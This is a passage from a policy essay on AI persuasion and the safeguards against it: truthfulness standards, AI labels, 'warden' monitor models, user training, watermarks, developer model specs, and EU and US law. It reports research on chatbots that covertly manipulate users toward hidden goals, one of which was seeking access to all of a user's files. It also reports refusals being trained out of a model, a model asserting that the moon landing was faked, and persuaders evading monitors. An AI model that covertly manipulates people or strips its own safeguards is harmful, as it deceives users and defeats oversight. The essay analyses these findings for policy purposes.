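But refusals leave the underlying ability in place. In simulated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated. FAR.AI had already trained the refusals out of GPT-4o, and anyone with an open model can attempt the same on their own computer. A truthfulness standard therefore gives more protection to people who use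 mainstream chatbots than to those targeted by a determined propagandist.

### Who decides what is true

Evans and colleagues warned that, under their proposal, politicians could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. The bodies could also settle on today's mistakes and make them harder to correct. To limit these dangers, they argue that the rules should target only egregious falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. Such rules would cover false claims about the polling place and the moon landing, but not most of the policy arguments in the persuasion experiments. MASK likewise excludes questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated.

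The line between the two is open to dispute. A reader's comment on *Truthful AI* compares fact-checks of two absolute statements, one by Donald Trump and one by Joe Biden, each contradicted by a few cases. The commenter says the checkers read Trump's statement strictly and called it false, but read Biden's loosely and called it an exaggeration. Whether or not that example is fair, fact-checkers do have this discretion, and they often disagree with one another.

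No institution can observe truth directly. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that a standard can therefore only require a system to seem credible to its judges, so developers who want to pass will train their systems to seem credible. A model trained this way might learn which sources its judges trust and which errors they miss, much as X's note-writing model could learn what raters like.

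Readers discussing *Truthful AI* proposed avoiding a single authority by letting people choose whether to have a truthfulness standard and which of several competing bodies applies it. One commenter feared that this would split the internet into separate camps, each with its own censorship. Another option is to restrict AI systems trained to persuade, which doesn't require anyone to rule on what is true. The British experiments suggest that such a rule would achieve little, because training with a reward model raised persuasiveness mainly in open models, which would be the hardest to police. The rule also wouldn't cover an ordinary model that an operator had told to use facts and evidence.

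### Telling people that a machine is talking

Labels that identify content as AI-written are meant to change how people receive it without altering the content itself. Early studies seemed promising. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several in which people rated a source as less competent, or an argument as less persuasive, when told that an AI had written it. But people can rate an argument poorly and still shift their views towards its conclusion.

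In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, labeled as the work of an AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or with no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human expert label, a difference that could have been chance, even though nearly everyone believed the label.

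Labels also fail to make AI less persuasive in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its aim. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost none of the participants learned anything new from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

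A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose. The shift fell to 6.3 points. The extra information reduced the shift about equally among people who had supported the policy and people who had opposed it. Participants saw all of this information together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. They may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had orders to deceive them, which an honest campaign's chatbot would not have.

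This is the largest effect of any of these labels, but it depends on the campaign describing itself truthfully. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A developer that hosts the chatbot can read the operator's instructions, so it could go further and write the notice from them. It couldn't do this for an open model running on a campaign's own machines.

General warnings about a chatbot's character seem to do less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not clearly change how right they thought they were in the conflict or how willing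 they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a "false sense of protection" from such labels.

The two results may differ because the British notice named the position the chatbot would push, while the banner described only what the chatbot might do. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about a policy than a compliment about themselves.

### A second model that advises the listener

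Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a safeguard that, unlike a notice shown before a conversation, can respond to what the persuader writes. A second language model, the warden, reads the conversation as it happens and sends the user notes when it detects signs of manipulation. The other AI never sees these notes, and the warden can't block or edit anything.

The researchers recruited 120 people and gave half of them a warden. Everyone made four decisions with help from an AI. In two, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, and in the other two it gave honest help. People without a warden made the decision the manipulative AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for people with one.

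| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Reduction in its success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |
| Setting up a coding assistant | Access to all of the user's personal files | 39 |
| Choosing a business plan | The riskier plan | 38 |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (could be chance) |

The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it watched. The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 kinds of decision, with a language model in the user's place. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The weakest wardens cut the figure to 13.5% and the strongest to 10.8%, so a small model that people run on their own computers might protect them nearly as well as a leading one, and would keep their conversations private. But the simulated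 users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulation is better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help real people.

The main cost is false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, wardens would prevent 20 × 0.35 = 7 bad decisions and cause 980 × 0.086 = 84. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, a warden does more good than harm only when at least

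8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) = 20%

of conversations are manipulative. The costs often won't be equal. In the coding task, for example, people whose warden gave a false alarm usually offered to upload a single file instead of opening a folder, which is a minor nuisance next to giving a stranger all their files. Still, the arithmetic favours turning a warden on for sales calls and campaign chatbots instead of leaving it on for everything.

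The tasks were also easier for a warden than a political argument would be. Participants had the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds in front of them, so the warden could point to evidence already in the conversation. If a chatbot used true statements to mislead people about a political candidate's record, the warden would have to find the missing fact elsewhere. A persuader that expected a warden could also learn to write arguments that don't look manipulative.

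### Teaching people how models work

Training would make listeners more resistant to persuasion without the need to monitor their conversations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 American participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that people would prefer, which showed them how a model can learn to persuade. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked with an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, solicited money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels while favouring a featured one.

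The training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. The result was only just statistically significant, and the payments were imaginary. Nobody tested how long the resistance lasts, and the effects of prebunking, which resembles this training, fade within months or sooner.

It is also unclear why the training worked. Participants' AI literacy scores went up, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. The trained group resisted both the charity appeal and the request for money without a cause. Fan and colleagues see signs that people were learning to tell good persuasion from bad, partly because the trained group rated the hotel assistant as more truthful. But that assistant was steering people towards a featured hotel, so the higher rating could equally reflect misplaced trust.

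### Marks, links, corrections and limits

Four other safeguards would make false claims easier to find and answer, help the answer reach the right people, or slow the persuader down. The best evidence on most of them comes from experiments designed to study something else.

Provenance marks record where a message came from. A publisher can attach a digital signature to a photograph or document, and any later change to the file invalidates the signature. If the county clerk signed her notices, a forger could copy the wording but not the signature. Signing would restore some of the cost of lying that keeps reports informative in Vaccari's model. Signatures help only readers who check them, and a screenshot does not preserve the signature.

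Developers can also mark text as machine-made. In one method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model picks words from one half more often. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from that half, give or take seven, so a marked text with 130 stands out. In a 20-word post, the same tendency gives 13 instead of 10, and ordinary writing has 13 or more about one time in eight. The mark is therefore hardest to detect in short posts, and rewording removes much of it. The label experiments suggest that telling readers about the mark would change few minds. The mark could do more for the supply condition, by helping platforms find networks of accounts that post machine-written text.

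Links to sources make claims easier to refute, since Africa Check estimates that finding the source is about half the work. If links saved all of that half, a refutation that needs $100 of human work would cost $50. In the earlier cost model, this would raise the share of false claims answered from only 0.4% to only 0.8%. Links may help more when software verifies them, as a tool did for quotations in the debates run by Khan and colleagues. But people can still mislead by citing real sources selectively.

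Automatic correction would let a chatbot's owner reach the people it misinformed, which newspapers and fact-checkers can't do as directly. If the chatbot has wrongly told 3,000 voters to vote at the library, the owner can identify them from its records and put a correction at the top of their next conversation. This would largely solve the problem of reaching those who return before election day. The nearest thing to a test is the debriefing in the conspiracy experiments, which brought belief below its starting level. But those corrections came within minutes, from researchers who had no reason to hide the error. A company would have to keep its users' conversations, learn of the mistake in time and admit it. The correction would also miss anyone who heard the wrong address from a neighbour.

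Limits on speed and length have the most direct evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as they did. The limits cut its effect by about 4 points, or roughly 30%, but it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater and could hold thousands of conversations at once. The study aimed to explain the AI's lead, so it did not test how ordinary users would react to such a slow chatbot. The same limits would probably weaken conversations that debunk conspiracy theories, which also work by supplying many relevant facts. A company could limit only political persuasion, but someone would then have to decide which conversations count as political persuasion.

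### Safeguards that steer belief

The main objection to protecting people from persuasion is that the protection is itself a form of persuasion. There is some evidence for this objection, since wardens made honest advice less effective and the training weakened a charity's appeal as well as a swindler's. A notice that halves a campaign's effect may do so whether the campaign's arguments are good or bad.

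The warden's notes on the investment task show how this can happen. When a manipulative broker pushed a bad fund, the warden told the user to stick to expected value, the average return a fund should produce. When an honest adviser recommended the fund with the best expected value, the warden sometimes presented the advice as possible manipulation and encouraged users who were worried about the worst case. It seems to have argued against whatever the other AI favoured. In politics, a warden like this would push people back towards what they already believed.

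One reply is that a warden only advises users, who can ignore it. This makes it different from a ban, but users can ignore a persuader too. People trusted the warden (3.9 out of 5 on average), and its advice changed many of their decisions.

Developers could instead let the warden comment only on methods of persuasion, such as false urgency, and forbid it to recommend a choice. This would probably make the warden considerably less protective. In the simulations, manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when wardens explained the problem and suggested what to do than when they could only signal a risk.

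A more persuasive answer is that people are still influenced without the safeguard. When there was no warden, the AI with a hidden goal achieved it in nearly two thirds of cases. The warden's errors should therefore be compared with the manipulation it prevents, much as the weak version of the counterspeech remedy compares officials' errors with the harm of uncorrected lies. The balance may differ between a sales pitch, where the user's own goal gives a standard for a good decision, and an argument about abortion.

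Letting people choose their own warden would keep any one company from steering everyone. But people may pick a warden that treats only the other side's claims as suspect, as Republicans and Democrats already tend to ask different chatbots for fact-checks.

Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of some values or groups than others. An evaluator could measure this bias by giving the warden pairs of equally honest arguments for opposite conclusions and counting the false alarms on each side, then publish both figures. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide which conclusion is right, but would still have to judge whether the arguments in each pair were equally honest.

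## What developers and governments now require, and what is missing

Developers can restrict their own models without having to justify the restrictions to a court, so company policies go further than the law in some respects. Those policies also leave more to the company's discretion.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can change the "root" rules, but developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and users can change many of the others.

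Under one root rule in the October 2025 version, the model must not help anyone manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is general. If a user says he is a 41-year-old father and asks the model to talk him out of voting for someone, it should give him general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit political campaigning and producing political messages at scale.

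The targeting rule restricts a method that was among the least effective in the British experiments. It may still make false claims easier to answer by discouraging campaigns from making a different one to each voter.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found no change to the "red lines", which include a promise not to allow targeted or large-scale manipulation. The revision groups the guidance under five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the spec, models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and they should not guess which slant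 someone wants to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave this way. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Counterspeech is especially difficult when a developer wants the model to be slanted and the user doesn't know. In one example from the 2025 version, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user who asks for its opinion gets a one-sided answer. OpenAI notes that the user may be unaware of the instruction but generally allows such customisation, though some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. By default the model also keeps the full text of a developer's instructions private, even though showing them to users is the form of disclosure with the best evidence behind it. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr,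 showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on rules. It says Claude should basically never lie to or deceive the people it talks with, and it counts paltering, which is deliberately creating a false impression with true statements, as deception. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A chatbot with secret orders to argue against its users' views on basic income would seem to fail that test.

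These honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't count as a lie. This is sensible, since debating students need one-sided essays. But a student's classmates know they are hearing one side, while readers of an anonymous post may not. Both companies' honesty rules mainly protect the person in the conversation, but much political falsehood reaches people who never spoke to the model. A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, followed an instruction to write that the moon landing was faked.

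### Persuasion as a frontier risk

The largest developers also publish frontier risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they would add if a model had them. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside threats such as cyberattacks. A model rated "high" for persuasion would have been as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country, and OpenAI said it would not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards. GPT-4o narrowly reached "medium" for persuasion.

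In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks. It said it would address the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Those measures can address ordinary propaganda, which the framework was poorly suited to catch. But the change also removed a commitment to measure persuasiveness before release and to hold back a model that was too persuasive. Later experiments in which AI beat champion debaters don't establish that any model would have been rated "high", because winning over paid participants one at a time falls far short of changing opinion across a country.

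Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework. It defined this as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. Anthropic made no commitments on persuasion in its 2024 policy, saying it did not yet understand the subject well enough. By 2026 it was testing Claude for harmful manipulation, though it called the result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive.

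All these thresholds are set for severe harm. A false rumour that keeps a few hundred people from voting would fall far below them, as would thousands of small falsehoods that each mislead someone slightly.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since February 2, 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Regulators don't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, only that the technique had that effect.

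Each of those conditions narrows the ban. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with dozens of claims may have informed them, misled them or both, and a regulator would have to show which. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. A single conversation that makes a voter a little more suspicious of a candidate probably falls short of significant harm.

The Act's disclosure duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, although the Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market. People who use AI professionally must disclose any deepfakes they make. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public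 about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These last two duties do not apply to people who use AI in a private capacity.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess, and mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. OpenAI had removed this risk from its own framework a few months earlier, but by signing it agreed to assess the risk in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on these risks, and Meta refused to sign. The code also asks for outside evaluators in many cases, which is more than the companies' frameworks promise on persuasion.

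### American disclosure laws

American states mostly require labels. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot do not break the law. The law would cover a campaign chatbot that posed as a volunteer, but not one that posed as a worried parent to argue about vaccines, because it would not be trying to sell anything or influence a vote. For the same reason, the law would not have covered the Zurich researchers' fake trauma counsellor.

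Several states also require labels on political advertisements made or altered with AI. Newsom signed California's requirement on the same day as the two deepfake bills that Mendez later struck down. It makes political committees disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an advertisement. Florida and Wisconsin passed similar laws in 2024. Wisconsin's fine is up to $1,000 per violation, which is small compared with the nearly half a million dollars campaigns spent on the average AI advertisement in 2026.

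Courts judge such requirements more leniently than bans. The main precedent on commercial disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The lawyer had little interest in withholding this fact, and his clients could only benefit from knowing it.

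Political speech gets more protection, but disclosure rules are still easier to defend than bans. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporate election spending and, by eight votes to one, upheld a rule that advertisements must name their sponsor. The government had to show a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important interest, such as informing voters. Unlike California when it defended its deepfake ban, the government did not have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work.

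The difference follows from the logic of counterspeech, because a label adds information and leaves the original message in place. An official who wrongly labels a video therefore does less damage than one who removes it. But a state would struggle to make every citizen disclose that a chatbot helped with a leaflet, because in 1995 the Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A label can also be so large that it crowds out the message, which is one of the problems with California's rule for satire.

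These precedents suggest how hard it would be to require each safeguard that researchers have tested. Courts have not ruled on most of these safeguards, so the middle column is a forecast.

| Requirement | Legal difficulty in the United States | Evidence on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A label stating that AI made a campaign advertisement | Low | Little or no reduction |
| A notice naming who runs a chatbot and what it will argue for | Fairly low, since it resembles a sponsor's name | Part of a notice that halved the effect |
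| Publication of a campaign chatbot's full instructions | Higher, since they reveal political strategy | The same notice |
| A limit on the length and speed of political messages by AI | High, since it singles out political speech | Cut the effect by about 30% |
| A requirement that political claims be true | Very high after *Alvarez* | Large reduction in support for conspiracy theories |

The requirement that is easiest to impose has the least effect. The notice in the second row looks the most promising, but nobody has tested it on its own.

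### The dispute over "suppression of accuracy"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has proposed treating an undisclosed slant in an AI model's answers as deception. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids companies from misleading consumers about things that affect their choices. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can. A company that steers its model away from a correct answer without telling users may therefore be misleading them.

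A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the disclosures would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) adds that they must be strong enough to counter any contrary impression from the company's marketing or design. A disclosure made only in the terms of service would presumably not be enough.

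A company that secretly told its chatbot to argue against basic income would clearly fit the conduct described in the FTC's proposal, and few other rules would cover it. The controversy is mostly about what other conduct the proposal covers. It came from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives". Colorado originally passed the Act to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

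The FTC maintains in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that steering a model may be deceptive even when a company does it to comply with state law, and that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Colorado could then penalize a company for leaving its model alone, while the FTC could penalize it for changing the model without prominently disclosing the change. But an agency's policy statement does not bind courts, so judges would have to decide whether the two laws conflict.

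Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees with the proposal that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers gave it objectives materially different from what those people would expect. He thinks several elements of the proposal rest on well-established principles, but that others depart significantly from how the FTC normally analyses deception. TechFreedom, which had defended counterspeech in the California appeal, published his comment, so the criticism doesn't come only from people who favour more regulation of AI.

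A more basic objection is that the FTC would have to decide what an accurate answer is before it could show that a company had suppressed one. That is easy for a polling address, but on a question such as the causes of unequal pay, an official could describe almost any answer he dislikes as ideological steering. The justices in *Alvarez* feared this kind of power on matters of public concern. Allowing companies to disclose the steering doesn't fully remove the danger. *Zauderer* requires such disclosures to be purely factual and uncontroversial, and a statement that a model puts some other goal ahead of the truth is neither. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court also warned that a government may not alter private speakers' editorial choices to achieve what it considers a better balance, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot's answers count as editorial choices.

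The proposal would be easier to defend if the FTC limited it to hidden instructions. Investigators could then compare a company's instructions to its model with its public statements, without having to judge the model's answers.

### What no rule provides

Most of these measures address the effect condition by trying to make the original message less false, less manipulative or easier to discount. Europe's machine-readable marks could also help with supply by exposing networks of fake accounts. But no rule described here requires or funds replies to false claims.

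Nothing requires a company to tell people that its chatbot misled them, so whether a correction reaches them depends on the company's goodwill. Signatories of the European code report serious incidents to regulators, not to affected users. Yet American law has long required similar disclosures in other fields. State laws make companies notify customers whose personal data has leaked. In the 1970s the FTC found that the makers of Listerine, a mouthwash, had falsely advertised that it protected against colds. It ordered them to include a correction in their next $10 million of advertising, and an appeals court upheld the order with a small change.

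The Listerine order also dealt with durability, because people saw the correction many times. A similar duty could apply when a chatbot gives users the wrong polling place or voting date. The correction would be factual, and the company could send it to the people who had received the error. Requiring corrections of contested claims would be much harder, because the company would have to announce that its answer about immigration, for example, had been wrong even if it sincerely disagreed. The duty would also give companies a reason not to look for mistakes or keep records, unless the law required them to do both.

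No general rule requires an independent audit of whether a chatbot's political answers lean in one direction. The evaluators in the European code examine whether a model could be used for serious manipulation, not whether its answers lean. A July 2025 executive order requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it covers only government purchases. A US state that wanted to go further would have to design the duty carefully, because in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that this forced platforms to take positions on controversial subjects. A law that let outsiders question a chatbot and publish the answers might fare better in court, since the company would not have to describe its own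 slant.

Auditors who send test questions can't see what the chatbot tells real users, whose earlier conversations may change its answers. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot brought up the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. An auditor who read 100 of the group's conversations, chosen at random, would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, but would have needed to read many more to tell a hidden instruction from an ordinary answer.

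Outsiders rarely get such a sample. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as effects on elections. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as part of such a service. The United States has no equivalent. The best figure on how often people ask Claude how to vote came from Anthropic, which chose what to count and when to publish it. Regulators could ask every large developer for the same figures, including how often its chatbot discusses an election, which sources it cites and how often its answers turn out to be wrong. Developers could supply these totals without handing over anyone's conversations.
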